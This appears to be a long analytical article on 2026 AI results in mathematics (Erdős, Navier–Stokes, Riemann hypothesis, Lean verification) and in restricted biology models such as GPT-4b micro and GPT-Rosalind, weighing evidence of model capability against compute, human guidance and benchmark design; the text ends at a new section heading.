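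First Proof, in February 2026, tested AI on research problems rather than contest problems. Leading mathematicians set ten problems that they had already solved in their own fields. OpenAI tried all ten with a model that was still in training (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). After hearing from experts, OpenAI thought at least five of the proofs were probably correct. It had initially thought its answer to problem 2 was probably correct too, but later conceded that it was wrong.

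OpenAI's staff were involved throughout. They suggested retrying strategies that had looked promising, asked for fuller explanations after experts commented, and passed text between the model and ChatGPT. For some problems they chose the best of several attempts. OpenAI admitted that this was not a properly controlled evaluation, and its account gives no token count or public model's score. An early version of the model solved two of the problems, and versions from later in training solved at least three more. The further training probably helped, but the later versions may also have benefited from hints based on earlier attempts.

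On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal general-purpose model had disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. The best arrangement then known, a carefully rescaled grid, gives n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better.

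For infinitely many values of n, the model's proof gives arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number greater than zero. The Princeton mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. Although this is small, it stays the same as n grows, so for large enough n the new arrangements contain more pairs than the old grids by any given factor.

OpenAI's team asked the model whether Erdős was right, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it, so people understand the result as well as accept it. The problem was one of a collection of Erdős problems on which OpenAI tested the model, and the announcement doesn't give the number of failures. OpenAI did plot its models' success rate on this problem against inference compute. Such a curve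 would help to distinguish the effect of a better model from that of more compute, but OpenAI's later announcements don't include one.

### How a computer checks a proof

From August onwards, most of the major results came with code in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. The author states the theorem precisely and spells out each step of the proof from axioms or from theorems that Lean has already accepted. A small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if there is a gap. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* contrasts this literal, rule-bound checking with the statistical way AI models work. A model may produce thousands of bad arguments before a good one, and the kernel will accept only the good one.

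Lean confirms that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, but a person has to check that this statement is the famous problem and not an easier one that resembles it. Reviewers also list the axioms the proof depends on, because an author could add the difficult part as an extra axiom. To guard against a bug in the kernel, they can check the same proof with other kernels written separately in different programming languages.

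Translating a large proof into Lean used to take a long time. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), the mathematician Alex Kontorovich describes a project to formalise a major theorem about prime numbers, in which volunteers with a few free hours at the weekend each took on one small goal. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra translated and checked its Navier–Stokes proof in 17 hours.

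Lean can establish that a theorem is true, but the proof reveals little about how capable the model was or how far it worked alone. The code doesn't record who chose the problem, what hints the prompts contained, how many runs failed or what the successful run cost. Lean's kernel would accept the same proof whether one agent wrote it in an afternoon or a mathematician solved the hard part and left the rest to a model.

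### Ten results and a partial control

On 1 August 2026, about a month before Astra's release, OpenAI published ten results from an internal version of the model. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* includes new limits on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space, a stronger theorem about quantum games, and the first known group that is not sofic. A group is a set with a rule for combining its members, and a sofic group is one that simpler, finite groups can approximate. OpenAI estimated that the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at the prices of its public model, GPT-5.6 Sol. People then prepared the manuscripts with the help of the same model, which also wrote a Lean certificate for each argument.

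Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, understood the figure as just under $2,000 per problem, which would make the total close to $20,000. Both figures exclude the problems that Astra failed to solve. Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success, but said it hadn't spent much on any of them.

OpenAI did not publish any attempt at the ten problems by a public model. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, gave them to Claude Fable 5, which was already public, and after 24 hours he reported solutions to five, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Alpöge said that Fable had worked autonomously from a generic prompt, without internet access, and that only one of its arguments was basically the same as Astra's. Others reported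 that Fable and Sol, used in their ordinary chat windows, could both prove that a non-sofic group exists. If all these reports are right, public models could solve six of the ten.

This makes the gap look smaller than OpenAI's announcement suggested. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, took it as proof that the public had fallen for a publicity exercise. But Astra had solved every problem on the list, so Fable could at best equal its score. Alpöge also knew that a model could solve these problems, whereas OpenAI's researchers had to search among problems that might have been hopeless. In Fable's favour, Alpöge had earlier used it to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra that isn't on OpenAI's list. A fair test would use problems chosen without regard to either model's successes.

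Henry Yuen, who proved a weaker version of the theorem on quantum games in 2016, gave the problem to the public model GPT-5.5 about a month before the announcement, but it made little progress. This was a single informal trial of an older model, though he ran it before anyone knew that an AI could solve the problem.

Mathematicians also questioned how original the results were. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University said the sphere-packing proof depended on an argument he and a collaborator had published in 2016, and he accused OpenAI of effectively plagiarising it. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reported that the main step in the non-sofic result combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. OpenAI corrected its claim that the problems had seen no progress for a decade and said it was meeting the standards expected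 of human mathematicians. The complaints concern credit and the size of the advance, and do not dispute the theorems themselves.

That month, an unreleased research version of Anthropic's Claude improved on decades-old work about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, a formula closely tied to the prime numbers. The result appears to come from the 36-hour, 31-million-token run that Parekh compared with a $200 subscription. Claude coordinated about 60 subagents during the run, according to Axios' *AI is changing math*. Two Anthropic mathematicians examined the result, and another employee produced a Lean version with Claude.

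### Navier–Stokes: a better model or a larger budget

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves. For a fluid of constant density they are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇ · u = 0

where u is the velocity, p the pressure, ν the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and f an outside force. Setting ν to zero gives the simpler Euler equations, and setting f to zero gives the unforced version of either. The open question was whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. Its official text offers four statements to prove. A and B say that an unforced fluid always stays smooth, while C and D say that blow-up can occur under some smooth force.

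On 8 September OpenAI published a proof of C and D. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) attributes the proof to an internal model "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra", which had been in training only since 28 August. On 1 September the company set groups of agents to work on every open Millennium problem and a few other problems, some of them easier. Nearly 100 agents found a blow-up for the unforced Euler equations in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler solution. About 88 hours after the effort began, a group of around 10,000 agents found the proof.

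Staff guided this work by telling different groups of agents to try different approaches, using OpenAI's coding agent Codex to gather the most useful ideas from each group, and passing those ideas on to the others. They also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model when it became available. The Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion output tokens, roughly 4,200 times as many as Claude's August run. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculates that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at Astra's public prices. At the same rate, the Navier–Stokes work alone would cost $6.5 million, in line with the several million dollars that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimated.

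Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had meanwhile spent almost a year on related problems with AI tools. Their work is the nearest thing to a comparison with public models:

| | Buckmaster and Alpöge | OpenAI, Euler | OpenAI, Navier–Stokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Euler blow-up with a smooth force | Euler blow-up without a force | Navier–Stokes blow-up with a smooth force |
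| Models | Claude and Codex, mainly with GPT-5.6 Sol | New internal model | The same model, later a further-trained version |
| Effort | Two mathematicians, almost a year | Nearly 100 agents, about 50 hours | About 10,000 agents, about 88 hours |

The columns differ in too many ways for a direct comparison. OpenAI had a newer model and far more computing power. Buckmaster and Alpöge used an older model and less computing power but directed the work with their own expertise. The three results are also different theorems. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Buckmaster and Alpöge also had a proof for a somewhat easier version of Navier–Stokes, which they had not yet verified. Two experts with commercially available tools had therefore come close to the prize problem. OpenAI's model could have been much better than Sol, or 10,000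 copies of a slightly better model could have been enough to solve it.

The Euler result is stronger evidence for a better model because it took far fewer agents. It used 100 agents for 50 hours, or 5,000 agent-hours, compared with up to 880,000 for 10,000 agents working 88 hours. If agents in both groups used tokens at the same rate, the Euler proof took somewhat under a billion tokens, or about $37,000 at Astra's prices. The estimate is rough because the number of agents changed during the work, but it suggests that a university department could afford to repeat the experiment with a public model. OpenAI could have settled more of the question by running GPT-6 Astra with the same prompts and number of agents. It used Astra for the Lean translation but has published no such run.

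The theorem looks secure, but the written proof in the accompanying paper doesn't correspond to the Lean code. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed this on 6 October, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code contains a different solution to the problem from the paper's. OpenAI said its models might have found two distinct proofs. In late November many people regarded the result as credible, although it had no formal recognition, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

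Buckmaster and Alpöge have since claimed to have proved the version without a force. Their 79-page paper of 20 November depends on a numerical certificate that they had not yet released, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster*. Two days later, nobody outside the team had checked it.

### The dispute over priority

Both sides agree that OpenAI began its effort after hearing a rumour. Buckmaster posted his and Alpöge's Euler result late on 7 September, about twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, with a statement about his dealings with the company. He suspected that OpenAI had pursued the forced version of the problem because it had learned of the pair's approach, which few other mathematicians were taking. According to his account in Scientific American, an OpenAI team was already working on Navier–Stokes and turned to "forcing" once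 it knew what the two men were doing.

Buckmaster was also concerned about the pair's data. They had used Codex in their research, and he asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on their sessions. He says the company told him the model did not look up user data, and did not answer when he asked again about training. He also alleged that Bubeck wanted Alpöge removed as an author because he works for Anthropic. Buckmaster says that when he threatened to make the exchange public, Bubeck asked him why he would ruin his career. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reported that Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory".

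OpenAI says it had heard that two Millennium problems had been solved and wanted to see what its new model could do. It says it gave all four versions of the Navier–Stokes problem, including the forced ones, to separate groups of agents. After completing its proof, it contacted the pair because it believed they had solved Navier–Stokes too. It says it offered to publish at the same time and recognise their priority. It then learned that they had solved the forced Euler problem, for which it gives them credit. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication and that nobody accessed the pair's user data. It concedes that it can't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped to improve its models, though it calls this "unlikely".

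Bubeck told reporters that OpenAI's Euler proof used a totally different method from the pair's, but that its Navier–Stokes proof used a similar one, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. Both teams relied on published work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, so the similarity doesn't prove copying. The two mathematicians had shown how to build a blow-up from infinitely many layers of smooth flow. The layers' combined force was not smooth, so the result fell short of the official problem, and both AI-assisted teams worked on removing that defect.

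Outsiders can't settle the question about data without OpenAI's prompts and training records, but the admitted facts already weaken any claim that the model worked entirely alone. A rumour that a problem has been solved, even a partly wrong one like this, is useful because it gives a company a reason to spend millions of dollars on that problem. The episode also gives mathematicians a reason to be careful with commercial tools. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) asks what happens when the company that supplies scientists' research tools can use vastly greater resources to compete with them.

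### Four thousand problems

After the September dispute, OpenAI said that its model had resolved more than 100 other open problems. The company approached several mathematicians about forming an advisory board, but they instead created an independent, unpaid body, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its nine members include Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and the physicist Edward Witten.

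AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) appeared on 29 September and drew on more than 600 replies from mathematicians. Its first request was that AI companies stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models that other scientists can't use. For companies that continue, it recommended several practices:

- For each result, publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost.
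- For a large batch, explain how the company chose the problems and how many of comparable difficulty the model failed to solve.
- Search the literature, credit earlier ideas, and translate proofs into Lean as far as possible.
- Deposit the papers in a scholarly repository that no AI company controls.
- Pay for the work of understanding the results, with existing non-profit institutions deciding who gets the money.

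A week later, on 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an internal model, in 372 groups of related results. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single agent answering a single prompt. The release includes Lean versions of many of the proofs and ten summaries of the model's reasoning.

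OpenAI followed part of the group's advice. It withheld the prompts and the computing time for each problem, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. It put the papers in its own repository on the code-sharing site GitHub and said it was still considering alternatives run by the mathematical community. It also argued that it should keep testing internal models on mathematics, in effect refusing the group's first request.

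The 372 groups of results from 4,000 problems amount to about 9 per 100. This rate is approximate because a group may answer more than one problem, and some groups contain only progress towards a solution. The published number of problems makes this much better evidence than a list of successes, because it shows that the model failed on most of what it tried as well as producing hundreds of results that OpenAI considered worth releasing.

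The total time used is unclear. The 372 results took an average of three hours each, or about 1,100 hours altogether. If the failed attempts took just as long, the whole exercise used about 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours per success. A well-funded customer could still match these budgets, but not the one for Navier–Stokes. If OpenAI's description is accurate, the October results are due more to the quality of the model than to the size of the budget.

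The yield can't show how far the model is ahead of public ones. Astra might have solved 8% of the same problems or almost none, and no one has published its score. The yield would also be higher if OpenAI's staff had picked the 4,000 problems for being within reach. Without the prompts, outsiders can't tell whether the model received only the problem or also a hint about the method. They could give the problems to a public model for three hours each, but they would have to use one trained before October and cut it off from the internet, where the answers are now available.

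Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), told Scientific American that claims about solving problems in one attempt with a single agent should count as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and other people can replicate the results. His objection concerns the model's autonomy, not the truth of the theorems, which Lean or a human reader can check. OpenAI replied that it is working to "responsibly release" the model. Customers could then test the claims only if they got the same model with similar limits on computing power and knew which prompts to use.

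OpenAI disclosed less of its next major batch of results. On 26 October it announced a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space a thin needle needs to turn around, and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely assumed limit on the speed of certain algorithms. It released the model's output for both so that experts could begin to study it. OpenAI also claimed to have solved half of another Millennium problem by proving that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically sound. It kept that 1,147-page proof private and asked five outside physicists to assess it.

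The physicists said on 10 November that they were satisfied, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They had confirmed that about a million lines of Lean code matched the problem, and they published the code. They said they did not claim to understand the written proof fully. OpenAI had still not released the written proof or said why. The other half of the problem, the mass gap, remains open.

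### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which takes complex numbers (numbers with a real and an imaginary part) and equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, as well as at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis is that these other points all have a real part of exactly 1/2. If so, the prime numbers stray as little as possible from their average spacing, and many theorems that mathematicians had proved only by assuming the hypothesis now hold outright.

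Alpöge released the proof as a Lean library of about 17 million lines in 175,187 modules, without a conventional paper. One day later, the organisations behind Lean and its main mathematical library, Mathlib, certified that the statement and proof were correct. They could check the statement quickly because Mathlib already contained a formal version of the hypothesis, which *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described more than a year earlier. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched that version.

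The reviewers took precautions against deceptive code as well as mistakes. They ran the checkers on an inert export of the proof so that malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two of the checkers have formal proofs that they can't accept an invalid argument. Sutherland found that the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms and published a log of his checks, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The Russian report *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) noted that a few additional checks were still running on 22 November, including a second pass over the full export by Lean's official kernel. The checks that had finished found no errors.

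The certified result also covers the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function, but not for every wider class. The Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its prize rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), in early December the institute had not decided whether the prize could go to a proof that relied so heavily on AI, and no one fully understood the argument yet.

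The proof is much weaker as evidence about an unreleased model. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* noted at the time that Alpöge's announcement didn't name the version of Claude. The outlet later described it as an internal version, which fits with Anthropic's use of an unreleased Claude on the zeta function in August. The company said then that it did not expect those methods to lead to a proof. Anthropic has not published how many tokens or failed attempts the proof took, or a public model's result on the problem.

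Alpöge describes the work as a collaboration. He chose the approach, starting from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. One technique in that proof doesn't work for whole numbers, and Alpöge says he found a chain of transformations to replace it. Claude then worked out how long the chain had to be and supplied other steps that Alpöge admits he hasn't mastered. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end. A model that can do this is very strong at mathematics, but it was guided by one of the few people able to do so. Testing whether a public Claude could have done the same would require Alpöge's prompts and notes from before the breakthrough, and a model that had never seen the finished proof.

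## Restricted models for proteins and drug research

Biology has no equivalent of Lean. To find out whether a new protein works, someone has to make it, put it into cells and measure what happens, and the measurements are noisy. Developers of biology models therefore rely on laboratory experiments on a model's designs and on written tests with known answers. As with a proof, a good result from either doesn't by itself show a capability gap.

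### How GPT-4b micro designs a protein

OpenAI built GPT-4b micro with Retro Biosciences, a start-up that works on ageing. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research* (2025) describes the model as a miniature version of GPT-4o, specialised for protein engineering.

A protein is a chain of amino acids. There are 20 common kinds, and biologists write each as a letter, so a language model can treat a protein as a piece of text. It predicts each amino acid from the ones before it and from whatever else is in the prompt:

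p(protein | context) = p(a₁ | context) × p(a₂ | a₁, context) × … × p(aₙ | a₁ … aₙ₋₁, context)

To design a protein, the model picks amino acids one at a time according to these probabilities.

OpenAI started from a scaled-down GPT-4o, which already had some knowledge of biology from ordinary text. It then trained the model further on a dataset of mostly protein sequences, along with biological text and three-dimensional structures converted into tokens. For much of this data, OpenAI added a written description of each protein, the sequences of its evolutionary relatives, and the proteins it is known to interact with. The relatives' sequences are useful because an amino acid that stays the same across many species is probably essential, while one that varies can probably be changed.

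Researchers can steer the model by putting the same kinds of context into a prompt. OpenAI found that the designs kept improving as prompts grew to 64,000 tokens. If each amino acid takes one token, a prompt of that length can hold about 200 proteins the length of SOX2, the first protein that Retro redesigned.

Most of GPT-4b micro's training data contained no structures, which suits proteins without a fixed shape. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, by contrast, was built to predict shapes. Retro's chief executive, Joe Betts-Lacroix, thinks the language-model approach works well on his company's targets because they are "floppy and unstructured", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new GPT-4b micro model optimizes proteins for longevity research*. The team wasn't sure how the model arrived at its suggestions.

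During development, larger versions trained on more data did predictably better on computer tests. OpenAI conceded that such tests often have limited value for protein models, because a higher score may not lead to better proteins, so it turned to Retro for laboratory tests.

### Redesigning SOX2 and KLF4

Retro works with the Yamanaka factors, four proteins (OCT4, SOX2, KLF4 and MYC) that can turn adult cells back into pluripotent stem cells, which can develop into any tissue of the body. The natural factors are inefficient, typically converting less than 0.1% of treated cells, and the process can take three weeks or more.

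SOX2 has 317 amino acids and KLF4 has 513. With 20 choices at each of these 830 positions there are 20⁸³⁰, or about 10¹⁰⁸⁰, possible pairs of sequences. No laboratory can search more than a tiny part of that space, so the model's task was to propose a small number of designs worth testing. The work had four steps:

1. Retro's scientists set up a screen in human fibroblasts, cells from skin and connective tissue. They checked it with the natural factors and with SOX2 variants that they had designed by hand.
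2. They asked GPT-4b micro for a varied set of new SOX2 sequences and tested them in the cells.
3. They did the same for KLF4.
4. They combined the best new versions of both proteins.

The screen measured markers, molecules that cells produce as they turn into stem cells. SSEA-4 appears early, while TRA-1-60 and NANOG appear late.

More than 30% of the model's SOX2 designs in the screen produced higher levels of key markers than the natural protein. OpenAI says traditional screens, which change only a few amino acids at a time, typically achieve less than 10%. The model's designs differed from natural SOX2 by more than 100 amino acids on average, or about a third of the protein. Random changes on that scale would almost certainly destroy the protein, so the model had learned something about which changes SOX2 can tolerate.

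For KLF4, 14 designs beat the best mixtures from the SOX2 screen, a hit rate of nearly 50%, which implies about 30 designs in total. In earlier work by other researchers, experts tried 19 single changes to KLF4 and found one improvement. The difference is too large to attribute to chance, but the experiments used different baselines. The new designs had to beat mixtures that already contained an improved SOX2, which was probably a harder test.

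OpenAI also contrasts the model's large edits with 15 years of work on hybrid SOX proteins, in which the variants differed from their natural components by only five amino acids. But it measured the model's designs by how much they differed from human SOX2. A design that borrowed a long stretch from another natural SOX protein would differ greatly from SOX2 without being especially novel.

### The fifty-fold figure

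OpenAI's headline result is that the redesigned proteins produced more than 50 times the expression of stem-cell markers that the natural proteins did. This figure compares marker levels, not the number of finished stem cells or how young the cells are, and OpenAI's post doesn't specify the marker or the day of measurement.

Such ratios are very sensitive to the baseline. If 0.1% of cells show a marker with the natural proteins and 5% with the new ones, the ratio is 50. If the true baseline is 0.2%, the ratio falls to 25, although the new proteins work just as well. In the experiment on the combined proteins, Retro detected no late markers on day 10 in the cells with natural proteins, so no ratio can be calculated for those markers on that day.

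The size of the difference also depends on when it is measured. The new proteins switched on the late markers several days sooner, so by day 10 they were well under way while the natural factors had barely started. The difference would presumably shrink somewhat by the end of the usual three weeks.

The other experiments are better evidence that the proteins work. Retro repeated the combined test three times. It then used a different delivery method on another type of cell, from three donors over 50. Within seven days, more than 30% of the cells began to show the markers SSEA-4 and TRA-1-60. The resulting stem cells had normal chromosomes and could develop into all three basic tissue layers of an embryo, so at least some of the cells had become real stem cells.

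The evidence on rejuvenation is weaker. Retro damaged the DNA of fibroblasts with a drug and measured how much damage remained. Cells given one of the new mixtures had less damage than cells given the natural factors, with a p-value of 0.04. This means that if the mixtures were equally good, a difference at least this large would appear about 4% of the time. OpenAI reports three such comparisons, and the usual correction for three comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.017. Only the comparison with cells that received no reprogramming factors meets that threshold.

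### Beating a laboratory baseline or a public model

All of these comparisons are with natural proteins, hand-designed variants or conventional screens. John Hallman of OpenAI compared the model with people, saying that its suggestions seemed better than what the scientists could produce by themselves. To show that the model outperforms public ones, Retro would have had to test designs from a public protein model in the same screen.

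OpenAI could have compared GPT-4b micro with public protein language models, which learn from sequences alone, without labels showing which proteins work. The review *AI for Biologists* (2026) reports that such models can predict the effects of mutations without training on measurements of those effects, and that researchers have used general ones to improve how well antibodies bind, with no training for that task. OpenAI's results don't show whether these models would also have found better versions of SOX2. They might have done much worse, since GPT-4b micro could also use written descriptions and information about a protein's partners.

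The missing experiment is a blind test of 30 designs from GPT-4b micro and 30 from the best public model in the same batch of cells. A third set of designs, from the small GPT-4o before its protein training, would show how much that training added. Retro had already built the screen, so the extra cost would have been modest.

Outsiders can't run the comparison because OpenAI developed the model for research and has not made it broadly available. Another laboratory could test the finished proteins if it had their sequences, but the post doesn't list them. OpenAI says that replication across donors, cell types and delivery methods has validated the finding, but the post credits only contributors from the two companies and cites no independent replication.

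Both companies also had an interest in a good result. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has invested $180 million in Retro, according to The Decoder. OpenAI discloses that he is an investor and says its research team formed the collaboration. The investment is a good reason to want the measurements repeated elsewhere, though it doesn't mean they are wrong.

### GPT-Rosalind against general models

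Unlike GPT-4b micro, which writes protein sequences, GPT-Rosalind is a large reasoning model that reads papers, queries databases, analyses data and plans experiments. OpenAI offered it to vetted American customers, including Amgen and Moderna (*Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026), and has since opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide.

This time OpenAI did publish comparisons with its public models. One used BixBench, a test of biological data analysis developed by an outside company, Edison Scientific. Rosalind scored 75.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 73.2%, a difference of 1.9 percentage points, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*.

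On LABBench2, which covers tasks such as searching the literature and designing protocols, Rosalind beat GPT-5.4 on 6 of 11 tasks. If the two models were equally good, Rosalind would still win 6 or more tasks half the time, so the count is no evidence of an overall advantage. Rosalind's largest gain was on a task about designing the materials for copying DNA, and it may well be better at that.

In early June OpenAI updated Rosalind, combining GPT-5.5's coding and tool use with further training in medicinal chemistry and genomics, so GPT-5.5 is the right public model to compare it with. The scores below come from OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*. The final column gives a rough estimate of how many questions a test would need to distinguish a difference of that size from chance.

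| Test | GPT-Rosalind | GPT-5.5 | Difference | Relative gain | Rosalind's token use | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedChemBench (medicinal chemistry) | 27.5% | 25.1% | 2.4 points | 9.6% | 7.2% lower | about 2,600 |
| GeneBench (genomics) | 21.6% | 20.4% | 1.2 points | 5.9% | 31% lower | about 8,900 |
| LabWorkBench (laboratory protocols) | 63.2% | 55.8% | 7.4 points | 13.3% | 5.3% lower | about 340 |

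OpenAI built all three tests. The calculation treats each question as simply right or wrong and each model's answers as independent, and uses the usual 95% standard:

n = 1.96² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two scores. The real requirement could be much lower, because both models answer the same questions and tend to do badly on the same ones. Repeated attempts and partial credit also reduce the noise. But GeneBench consists of long analyses of realistic data, and a test with thousands of them would be unusually large. OpenAI's text gives neither the number of questions nor a margin of error.

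The LabWorkBench result is the most convincing of the three because its margin is the largest and OpenAI says the test uses proprietary data that the models can't have seen in training. Rosalind also scored higher on all three tests while using fewer tokens, so it probably has a small real advantage. On GeneBench, using almost a third fewer tokens matters more to a customer than the extra 1.2 points.

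OpenAI also reports that Rosalind leads on LifeSciBench, a broader test that OpenAI designed and had outside experts judge. In *OpenAI research and product leads detail GPT-Rosalind capabilities and benchmarks*, Buntz (2026) points out that the ranking includes GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but none of Anthropic's models. The ranking therefore can't show that Rosalind was ahead of the best public model, which might have been a Claude model.

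OpenAI also offers the scientific tools around Rosalind to people who don't have the model, through a free plug-in that connects its public models to more than 50 databases and biology tools. A laboratory that compared Rosalind plus the plug-in with a public model in an ordinary chat window would therefore attribute some of the plug-in's benefit to Rosalind.

### The Dyno test and the best of ten

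A test with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, produced the result that attracted most attention at Rosalind's launch. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a specialised AI model for drug discovery* called it the most striking sign of the model's performance. Dyno supplied unpublished RNA sequences, so the answers couldn't have been in the training data. The model had to predict what given sequences would do and then generate new ones. OpenAI compared the model's scores with 57 earlier scores from human experts.

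Rosalind's best submission out of ten ranked above the 95th percentile of the 57 human expert scores on the prediction task and at about the 84th percentile on the generation task.

Taking the best of ten submissions raises the ranking considerably. The best of ten drawn at random from the experts' range would typically land at about the 93rd percentile, because 0.5^(1/10) is about 0.93. Rosalind's prediction score is only slightly above that level, and its generation score is below it. This comparison somewhat understates Rosalind's performance, since ten answers from one model resemble each other more than ten experts' answers do. Still, a single typical submission from Rosalind would probably have ranked well below the published figures.

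Whether the best of ten is a reasonable measure depends on the task. A laboratory designing a new RNA sequence can make ten candidates and keep the one that works, but a scientist who wants a prediction can't pick the best of ten without already knowing the answer.

OpenAI published no score for GPT-5.4 on Dyno's sequences. The test compares a restricted model with people, as Retro's experiments did, but it was much better protected against memorised answers.

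### What newer general models did to Rosalind's lead

On 30 October OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, again only to approved organisations. It has the same weights as the public GPT-6 Astra, with no additional training data or finetuning, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), which summarises the system card. OpenAI's restricted biology model therefore no longer has specialised training, but differs from the public model in what it refuses and who may use it.

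It nevertheless did far better than the previous version, GPT-Rosalind-5.5. Its score rose from 28.9% to 49.6% in medicinal chemistry, from 16.7% to 37.7% in genomics, and from 44.0% to 61.3% on tasks contributed by working scientists. The first two gains are about 21 points each, whereas specialised training in June had added 2.4 points in medicinal chemistry and 1.2 in genomics. At least on OpenAI's own tests, a better general model raised scores many times more than the specialised training did.

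Fewer refusals can't easily explain the improvement, because the older Rosalind-5.5 refused even less often. On a set of questions about biological risk, Rosalind-5.5 refused 1.8%, Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% and GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2%. Rosalind-6 answered 78.3% correctly and Astra 63.3%. Excluding refusals, their accuracy is roughly the same, at 86% for Rosalind-6 and 89% for Astra. These adjusted figures are approximate because OpenAI combined 32 attempts to calculate accuracy. One would expect similar figures from two models with the same weights.

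The October scores also cast doubt on Rosalind's lead over GPT-5.5 in genomics, the smallest difference in June. OpenAI reported a genomics score of 21.6% for Rosalind in June and 16.7% for Rosalind-5.5, apparently the same model, in October. This drop of 4.9 points is four times Rosalind's June lead. The test or its settings may have changed, and OpenAI says the October genomics test didn't use the production configuration.

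In November OpenAI published a version of MedChemBench. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* describes it as a test of reading molecular structures, interpreting experiments and choosing which compounds to test next. It has 99 problems drawn from 117 papers and patents. The public GPT-6.2 Astra scored 84.5%, GPT-6 Astra 83.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol 58.2%, according to Infobae's *OpenAI creó una prueba para medir si la IA puede razonar* (2026). These scores are on a different scale from June's, when no score OpenAI reported reached 30%, so the difference does not show that ability tripled in five months.

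Scores also varied widely between tasks. GPT-6 Astra earned 95.4% of the credit for reconstructing molecules but only about half for selecting compounds and predicting their properties, tasks closer to what a drug chemist needs. On one problem, which involved assembling a molecule with a ring of 18 atoms, Astra was right in all ten attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. OpenAI tested only its own models, without tools, and can't rule out that they had seen the papers in training. It cautions that the scores don't show whether a model can discover a drug.

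### General models that design proteins

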